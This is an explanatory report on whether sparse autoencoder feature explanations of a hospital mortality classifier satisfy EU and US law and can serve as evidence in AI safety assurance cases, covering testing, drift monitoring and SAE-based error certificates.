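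An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the customer should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that the customer could check this information. The Court of Justice, however, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in terms that let her understand which of her personal data the agency had used. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

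The two-feature explanation does fairly well by this standard because it is short and names facts that the patient can dispute. If she hasn't walked unaided since her operation, she now knows that the note is wrong about something that affected her care. A printout of all 8,192 weights would fail for the same reason as the formula.

The explanation doesn't show her how much the walking mattered, though. It would help her more to know that without the record of independent walking, her predicted risk would have been 45 percent instead of 12, and the hospital would have followed her up. The hospital can find this out without an SAE by deleting that line from the note and running the classifier again, which works even if the classifier isn't interpretable. This is also more accurate than subtracting the feature's contribution from the score, because deleting the line can change other features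 too.

The words "actually applied" create a problem for some uses of SAEs. If the hospital runs a fine-tuned model but takes its explanations from an SAE probe trained on the same notes, the explanations describe a procedure the hospital didn't apply. The Court dealt with a similar mismatch in the credit case, where it required the agency to explain any difference between its real assessment and the score it had sent the customer. An explanation that leaves out the template heading seems open to the same complaint. At another hospital, a heading might lower a patient's score and deprive her of follow-up. A list of purely clinical features would then give her nothing useful to contest.

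Under the Court's ruling, a company that supplies the classifier can't refuse all disclosure by claiming that its dictionary and weights are trade secrets. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the patient may see. The Court also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever that would reveal a trade secret.

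### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor considers the score but decides for herself, the patient may not be able to rely on Article 22. But human involvement isn't always enough to avoid the rule. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), in which the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It's unclear how this would apply to a hospital, but a ward that follows up every patient who scores above 20 percent and nobody below would seem to draw strongly on the score.

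The patient's right to an explanation is therefore weakest where doctors exercise the most judgement. This is defensible, since the patient can ask the doctor to explain the decision. But if a hospital shows doctors a feature list so that they can question the score, it may also reduce what the patient can demand under the GDPR.

If the decision is fully automated, a good explanation isn't enough to make it lawful. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It is stricter about sensitive data, including health data, so the hospital would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

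### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which can include medical software and systems that help judges research and apply the law. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for a hospital or court to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand those limitations, guard against relying on the system too much, and override it. Article 14 gives interpretation tools as an example of what can help them read the output, but the Act doesn't prescribe any particular kind. A feature list could be one such tool. It would not help with Article 15's requirement for appropriate accuracy and robustness, because the list can include "raised by acute kidney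 failure" whether the classifier's AUC is 0.87 or 0.6.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so hospitals and developers still have time to work out what they will need.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a patient wouldn't lose this right just because a doctor was involved. However, the article covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those that triage emergency patients or assist judges. It wouldn't cover a mortality classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

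Even where Article 86 applies, the two-feature explanation covers only part of what the article requires, because it describes only how the classifier reached a score. To explain the decision, the hospital would also have to tell the patient that it follows up patients who score above 20 percent, and whether a doctor reviewed her case and agreed.

### Whether a doctor can check the recommendation

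In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of that law, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the 2022 version that preceded it. Software has to meet four conditions to be excluded:

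1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces.
2. It works with medical information, which includes discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

A classifier that reads discharge notes easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because FDA expects software to offer a choice of options and the classifier gives a single risk. But FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules when only one output makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, based on patients' characteristics and published clinical evidence.

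FDA still treats software as a device if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, because a doctor who must act quickly probably won't have time to review the reasons. It reaches the same conclusion about software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate. The guidance has no example of predicting death within 30 days of discharge. A developer could argue that the doctor has days to consider the prediction, but that argument would be weaker if a hospital used the score to stop patients from leaving.

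The explanation matters most for the fourth condition, and one of FDA's examples shows how far it would go toward meeting that condition. A hypothetical program reads a patient's records after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and tells doctors about its purpose, intended patients and overall performance. FDA says the program is still a device, for three reasons. Doctors can't tell which parts of the record it uses. They don't have enough detail about the development and validation data, such as ethnicity or the mix of cases from different sites, to judge whether the results would hold for their own patients. They also get no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

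The explanation "Raised by acute kidney failure, lowered by independent walking" covers only the last of these. A doctor would still need to know whether the training data came from one hospital or many, and how the classifier performed on new patients. Even on the key variables, the explanation is adequate only if it omits nothing important. FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that don't omit material information, and a heading that determines whether a patient is above the threshold is surely material.

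FDA also recommends telling the doctor what is unknown about the patient, such as missing or unexpected data. Feature lists are bad at this, because when "acute kidney failure" is missing from the list, the doctor can't tell whether anyone tested the patient's kidneys. A message that the note contains no kidney results would be more useful, and ordinary software can produce it.

Another of FDA's examples meets the fourth condition without showing the doctor a model's internal workings. The program suggests follow-up options for patients with a chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. It tells the doctor where the step counts come from and summarises in plain language how it uses them. It also compares the patient with similar people in its database and warns if several days of data are missing. FDA accepts other approaches too, as long as the doctor can review the basis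 of the recommendation herself. A mortality classifier could perhaps do something similar by showing her the outcomes of comparable past patients.

FDA regulates software that fails the fourth condition as a device. This gives developers an incentive to produce convincing feature lists, which could help them argue that a classifier isn't a device and so avoid oversight that might have tested whether it works. FDA asks for validation results either way, but for software that isn't a device it expects the doctor to assess them. It also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and there is little evidence that feature lists prevent it.

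If the classifier is a medical device, explanations are only one part of what regulators look for. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles that recommend telling users about a machine-learning device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when that information is available.

### A risk score with secret weights

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the company that makes COMPAS keeps its weights secret. Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity without knowing how the company calculated it. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It reasoned, in part, that Loomis could check the inputs because they came from his own answers and public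 records.

The court required the score to come with a warning to judges that the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors, and that the score describes groups of offenders rather than the individual. Judges also had to be told that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders.

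An explanation like the patient's would give a judge more information about the model than the court required, but none about the limitations the court most wanted judges to see. A sentencing judge who read "risk raised by previous arrests, lowered by steady employment" would understand the score a little better. But she might also mistake it for a finding about the defendant, which the warnings are meant to prevent.

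Under *Loomis*, a defendant can correct wrong inputs but cannot challenge the weights. Rudin thinks he should be able to do more. If the score really came from a list of weighted features, seeing that list would let him object, for instance, that his arrests count three times as much as his job.

### AI output as evidence in court

The standards for expert evidence are stricter. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This covers an expert who relies on a classifier, but it doesn't clearly cover a printout from a witness who only ran the software. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks American evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI but have a gap here. He notes that no rule squarely prevents a police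 officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to hold AI output to the standards of Rule 702 even when no expert presents it. The committee's May 2026 revision would ordinarily require the party offering the output to provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence", though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

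Suppose the patient with the 12 percent risk dies three weeks after discharge and her family sues the hospital. Their lawyer runs her note through a different classifier and offers the printout as evidence. It puts her risk at 60 percent, raised by acute kidney failure and lowered by independent walking. The committee's note on the draft lists questions that a judge would usually consider:

- Do the training data represent the people involved in the case?
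- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- What records does it keep, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have independent evaluators tested it, and does the other side have access to it?
- Does the other side know enough about how and why it works?

The printed explanation helps only with the last question, and only a little. The committee compares the information that the other side should receive with what a human expert would disclose. A doctor who testified that kidney failure had raised the patient's risk would have to say by how much, how she knew, and what else she had taken into account. The hospital's lawyers could cross-examine her on each answer, which they can't do with a printed explanation.

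An SAE could help an expert answer some of these questions. The family's expert could ablate the kidney feature to show how much it mattered, and report how much of the score came from the reconstruction error. The hospital's expert could look for a template heading that the printout didn't mention, but would need access to the classifier and the SAE. That access is probably more useful to the hospital than any explanation the family chooses to print. The question about reproducing the output is another reason to keep the original SAE.

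The committee's note to the draft advises judges that they should usually find that a system nobody can explain hasn't met the standard of reliability. This gives some reason to use SAEs, but the note also allows an exception. An expert can explain how the developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The draft has no corresponding exception for a system with a good explanation but no evidence of reliability.

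The draft also doesn't define how complete an explanation has to be. One judge might accept the exact final sum of an SAE probe as an explanation, while another might object that the feature strengths in that sum are themselves unexplained. A party with good validation studies could avoid this argument.

The American Association for Justice objected that the version of the rule published for comment was so broad that it could make routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, harder to admit, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants over poor ones. That concern would apply to SAEs, because a family suing a hospital would need someone who could test the features and defend the labels. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union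 and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts already face AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to release the revised draft for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The current draft covers any machine-based system that makes predictions towards objectives set by people. This clearly includes the mortality classifier, but might also include a spreadsheet that adds up a patient's risk factors. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving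 towards shelving the AI rules project. If they do, an expert who relies on a classifier will still have to satisfy Rule 702, but a printout offered by a witness who knows nothing about the system will remain in the gap that Bellin describes.

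## What can features add to an assurance case?

A hospital that followed every rule in the last section would still have to decide for itself whether its mortality classifier is safe enough to use. It might have test results, a feature audit and a monitoring plan, but no account of how they justify the decision. An *assurance case* provides that account by stating a claim about the system, breaking it into smaller claims, and giving evidence for each, along with an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

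*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at the University of York for building assurance cases. A case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for one hospital doesn't carry over to another.

AMLAS has six stages. The developers first work out how the classifier could contribute to harm, then turn this into measurable requirements. The next four stages cover the data, training, testing on data the developers haven't seen, and deployment. At each stage, the developers add a piece of the argument and must state its assumptions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process.

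In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Jia and colleagues explain why machine learning is hard to fit into this scheme. Engineers usually check a system against a specification, but nobody can write down exactly which patients will die within 30 days, which is why a hospital would need a classifier. They use the example of a system that advises on taking patients off a ventilator to show where explanations can serve as evidence in a safety case. They conclude that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety by themselves, and that clinical trials will often still be necessary.

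### A case for the mortality classifier

In the earlier invented example, 370 of 10,000 discharged patients die within 30 days, and the hospital can follow up 1,000. Suppose doctors using their own judgement would choose 180 of the 370 for follow-up. The top claim might be that, among adults discharged from this hospital, the classifier will choose at least 200 of the 370 without causing serious new harm. The table breaks this claim down.

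| Claim | Main evidence | What features could add |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows how the classifier could harm patients | A review by doctors, nurses and safety engineers | Cues nobody expected, such as the template heading |
| 200 of the 370 is a good enough target | Records of whom doctors follow up now | Nothing |
| The training notes resemble the hospital's own | A comparison of patients, wards and templates | Features far more common in one set than the other |
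| The classifier meets the target on new patients | Tests on notes the developers never saw | Ideas about which notes to test |
| It will go on meeting the target | Outcomes of discharged patients | Early warning that the notes have changed |
| An updated version is at least as good | The same tests, run again | Groups of notes on which the versions differ |

Features are not the main evidence for any of these claims. They would matter more if the hospital also claimed that doctors will catch the classifier's errors by reading feature lists, but that claim needs its own test. Hawkins and colleagues suggest one for an eye-disease system that produces a map of the retina as a step toward its diagnosis. Testers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to see whether the maps are clear enough to interpret. Similarly, a hospital could give doctors the feature lists without the risk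 scores and ask which patients they would worry about.

Giving explanations a formal role in safety work has some support. For example, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for doing this in the UK's National Health Service.

### What tests on patients can establish

*Outside validation* means testing the classifier on patients from another hospital. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cites a 2018 study of a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific artefacts in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. Those artefacts would help the detector score well in a test at the hospital that supplied the X-rays. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting death among intensive care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which depend on how full the hospital is. A model could therefore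 become less accurate at the same hospital when it fills up, such as during a bad winter.

In a *silent trial*, the classifier scores new patients as they leave the hospital, but nobody treating them sees the scores. After 30 days, the hospital compares the scores with what happened. This can expose practical faults that are hard to see in archived records, such as notes that doctors don't finish until a week after discharge. It takes time, though, because a three-month trial would include only about 92 deaths.

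Neither kind of test shows what happens once doctors act on the scores. The hospital needs a *prospective study* for that, one that follows patients from the start and ideally chooses at random which wards or patients the classifier is used for. An accurate classifier may not help anyone if the follow-up visits don't prevent deaths. If the visits do prevent deaths, some patients with high scores will survive, and the classifier will look less accurate than it did in the silent trial.

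Even a test without a single failure leaves some uncertainty, and there is a simple rule for how much. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule is useful for narrow kinds of failure but not for the classifier's overall performance, because a classifier that finds 200 of 370 deaths has already missed 170. Suppose the hospital deletes the template heading from 300 randomly chosen notes that contain it, and no patient crosses the follow-up threshold. The hospital can then be 95 percent confident that the deletion would move fewer than about 1 percent of such patients across the threshold. A single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6 percent (4.7 in 300). To get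 the bound below one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 notes and no failures.

The tests also have to be independent, because ten notes about one patient provide much less evidence than ten notes about ten patients. The bound applies only to the kind of notes the hospital sampled, so it doesn't cover notes written in a template introduced next year.

### Using features to choose tests

Random sampling works badly for rare conditions. If one patient in 1,000 has endocarditis, a sample of 3,000 notes will include about three of them. Three correct results show only that the failure rate for endocarditis is probably below 63 percent. An SAE feature for endocarditis could help the hospital collect 300 such notes from its archive, and 300 correct results would lower that bound to 1 percent.

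But that bound covers only the notes on which the feature is active. The feature may be inactive on notes with unusual wording, and those could well be the notes the classifier handles worst. The hospital should also search for notes by diagnosis code, which doesn't depend on the SAE.

Features could also reveal gaps in a test set. Hawkins and colleagues mention methods that record which neurons a set of inputs activates, much as programmers check which lines of code their tests run. A hospital could list the features that are often active on its current notes but rarely on its test notes, then look for more notes that activate those features. This can only find gaps that the dictionary has a feature for.

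Developers should audit features on development data, as an earlier section's examples mostly did, and not on the final test notes. AMLAS requires that developers have no access to the verification data, because they might otherwise fix the particular cases in it instead of the general fault. If they read the features of the final test notes and then adjust the classifier, those notes are no longer an independent test.

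### Monitoring drift and checking updates

AMLAS requires monitoring of a model's internal states as well as its outputs after deployment. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose a way to do this with an SAE. Their score rises when the SAE reconstructs an activation badly, or when features that are usually inactive become active:

$$E(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

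Here $s$ is the typical reconstruction error on the training data and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ was active there. A feature active half the time adds nothing, because the logarithm is zero. With natural logarithms, a feature active 1 percent of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

The researchers trained a small GPT-2 on simple stories without typing errors, then added errors to new stories. When every word had an error, nearly 30 percent more features were active at layer 6. The average score rose from 528 on clean text to 569 when half the words had errors. When only a fifth of the words had errors, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so a monitor for changes of that size would probably have to average over many notes.

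Small changes in the input can make a model much less accurate. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a broad exam benchmark fell from 67 to 51 percent when 5 percent of the words in the questions had a typing error. On reading questions, it matched the exact answer 60 percent of the time with clean passages and 49 percent with automatic transcripts of the same passages read aloud. A hospital could see a similar drop in accuracy if its doctors switch from typing to dictation.

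This score avoids many of the problems described so far because it needs no labels and doesn't depend on any particular feature being stable. Suresh and colleagues report that it changes little across SAEs with different random starting values, but they restrict the method to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Mu and Chen's SAEs always have 64 active features per token, so an increase in that number could never serve as a warning.

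The hospital also can't use a score with no labels to find out what changed. It could find out by monitoring individual features, but this would produce false alarms. If each feature's alarm goes off by chance in one month out of a thousand, monitoring all 8,192 features in a dictionary would produce about eight false alarms a month. Monitoring only the 20 features that matter most to the classifier would produce about one every four years.

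Some alarms will reflect a change in the features but not in the patients. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that rewording a request can activate different features even when its meaning stays the same. Across 27 SAEs and eight language models, these shifts often recur in a consistent direction, so a hospital could learn to recognise the common ones. It shouldn't simply ignore them, because in those experiments the features that shifted most consistently contributed more to a classifier's output, on average, than the features with the largest weights.

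Other changes will trigger no alarm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer. If a new drug halves the deaths from kidney failure, the notes and their features may look the same as before, while the classifier's predictions become too pessimistic, an error that can be detected only from the outcomes. Features are useful mainly because they can signal a new template on the day it appears, at least 30 days before the deaths can be counted.

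An update needs the same assurance as a new system, and AMLAS applies its deployment stage to every later version. The obvious check is to run the old and new versions on the same notes and read the notes on which they disagree. If they disagree on thousands, features could help to sort them. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on word representations joined to the probabilities that language models assign to the words, and looks for features that mark where one model does better than another. An adapted version might show that an updated classifier does worse on notes about dialysis, even if its overall AUC is unchanged. *BehaviorBox* compares language models, though, so someone would first have to test whether the method works for classifiers.

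### A certificate that goes through the SAE

If a hospital relies on features to find hazards in a fine-tuned model, its assurance case also needs a claim that the SAE captures enough of what the model does. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) offers a mathematical test of something close to this. It uses measurements of a language model's SAE-rebuilt copy to derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text.

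They begin by running the SAE on a separate set of texts and collecting every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. This is the *feature pool*. The *proxy* is the language model with its activation at one layer replaced by an SAE reconstruction that uses only features from the pool. With confidence $1-\delta$, after testing on $N$ texts, the model's true average loss $R$ satisfies

$$R \le \hat{R}_{\text{proxy}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,(\hat{\eta} + 2a + b)$$

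where $a = \sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/2N}$ and $b = \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)/2N}$.

The first term is the proxy's average loss on the test texts. The *reconstruction gap* $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference between the model's loss and its loss with an unrestricted reconstruction. The *mismatch* $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of test texts that need a feature outside the pool. The restriction could do any amount of harm on those texts, so the formula assumes the largest possible difference in loss, $\Delta$, for each. The terms $a$ and $b$ allow for the chance that the test texts were unusually easy.

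Testing the model directly requires only its own observed loss and one such allowance:

$$R \le \hat{R} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

In an invented example, a classifier labels contract clauses. Each wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0, so $\Delta = 1$. A law firm tests the classifier on 10,000 clauses and wants 95 percent confidence.

| | Direct test | Through the SAE |
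|---|---|---|
| Observed error | 5.0% | 6.0% (proxy) |
| Reconstruction gap | | 2.0% |
| Mismatch | | 1.0% |
| Allowance for sampling | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| **Upper bound on error** | **6.2%** | **13.4%** |

Using the SAE more than doubles the bound. With a million clauses, the bounds would be 5.1 percent without the SAE and 9.4 percent with it, so more data would not eliminate the difference. Both calculations assume that the test clauses are independent and that future clauses come from the same mixture. If the firm takes on a client whose contracts are different, neither bound applies.

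Overall error would be the wrong loss for the mortality classifier, because so few patients die. The hospital should bound the share of deaths the classifier misses, but then only the 370 deaths count as test cases. The allowance for sampling becomes 6 percentage points for the direct test and 23 through the SAE, which would make the SAE bound nearly useless.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that direct testing gives a tighter bound. But direct testing bypasses the SAE, so it can't show whether the SAE preserves the model's behaviour, which is the question their certificate addresses. They call the certificate *non-vacuous* if its bound is below the loss of a program that assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.

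The researchers tested three language models on English web text. The table gives losses in bits per token, so lower is better. The stricter bound must hold for every possible pool of the same size at once. They report each model's results at about the smallest test set for which this bound became non-vacuous. Gemma 2B predates the Gemma 2 family.

| Model and layer | Test texts | Direct bound | Bound through the SAE | Stricter bound | Uniform guessing |
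|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 12 | 3,008 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 | 5,008 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

All three pass, but uniform guessing is a very low standard. A program that knew only which words are common would beat it easily.

In Llama 3 8B, the result depends heavily on the layer. The next table shows six of the eight layers tested. Agreement is how often the model and its SAE-rebuilt copy have the same most likely next token. Here, the copy has no pool restriction.

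| Layer | Reconstruction gap | Agreement | Bound with unlimited test data | Texts needed for the stricter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 1% | 26.3 | Never enough |
| 12 | 6.8 | 15% | 19.3 | Never enough |
| 16 | 5.4 | 18% | 17.05 | Never enough |
| 20 | 3.5 | 36% | 12.5 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 47% | 10.7 | 150,000 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 67% | 7.2 | 10,000 |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits, so no amount of testing would help at layers 4 to 16. The SAEs at later layers reconstruct activations more faithfully, and errors introduced there grow less before they reach the output. The early layers may look worse than they have to because this SAE was built for 192 active features per token and the researchers allowed 64. The differences between layers were much weaker in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern isn't general.

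Even at layer 30, the copy's most likely next token differs from the original model's about a third of the time. A certificate can therefore be non-vacuous for an SAE that most people wouldn't call a faithful copy.

The mismatch term can also make the bound much higher than the proxy's actual loss. When the researchers dropped every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the pool-building texts, 89 percent of test texts needed a missing feature, compared with 0.3 percent before. The bound for layer 30 rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits, although the proxy's loss barely changed. So an SAE can fail certification by this method without being a poor copy.

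This kind of certificate would support a limited claim about the classifier's average behaviour at the hospital. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal exclude the questions of whether features are interpretable and whether they cause the output. An average can also hide failures concentrated in one group of patients. A 2 percent gap over 10,000 patients could come from 200 scattered cases, or it could include every patient with endocarditis. A hospital that uses an SAE probe does not need the certificate, because the features are the probe's only input and a direct test covers the whole classifier.

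### Where tests cannot reach

The best argument for including features in the case is that tests can only sample what already exists. The hospital can't test the classifier on next year's template, and may not think to invent one. If an audit shows that the heading has a large weight, the hospital learns about the danger before the template changes. Features can also help with failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Someone who found a feature that responds to a particular combination of drugs could write test notes about that combination, whereas a random sample might need 30,000 patients to include one who takes it.

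Critics can reply that many claims in an assurance case are about what the classifier doesn't do. The hospital wants to claim, for example, that the classifier doesn't rely on formatting or race. A feature list is weak evidence for either claim, because the dictionary may have no feature for the cue, or the feature's label may not mention it.

Instability does less harm when the hospital uses a feature as a lead to test. If only one SAE in five has a heading feature, that is enough to suggest deleting the heading, and the result of the deletion doesn't depend on any SAE. Failing to find a fault is also better evidence of its absence when more SAEs are trained, but the improvement is limited because absorption or a misleading label can affect all of them in the same way. Five SAEs would all miss a fault only 3 percent of the time if each had an independent 50 percent chance of revealing it,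 but shared failures make that figure too low.

Behavioural tests also have trouble showing that a classifier doesn't use certain information, such as race. Deleting every mention of race from a note leaves in the conditions and social details that correlate with it. A test can support a narrower statement, such as "deleting these 12 headings moves fewer than 1 percent of patients across the threshold". This form seems right for the hospital's claims because a reader can see which changes each claim covers.

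Whatever remains should appear in the case as an assumption, with a plan for what happens if it fails. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector was built for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The hospital could assume that its templates stay the same and have its records department report any change. If a template changed, doctors could choose the 1,000 patients themselves until somebody had tested the classifier on the new notes. These steps don't require an SAE, although the hospital might have needed one to find out that the template mattered.
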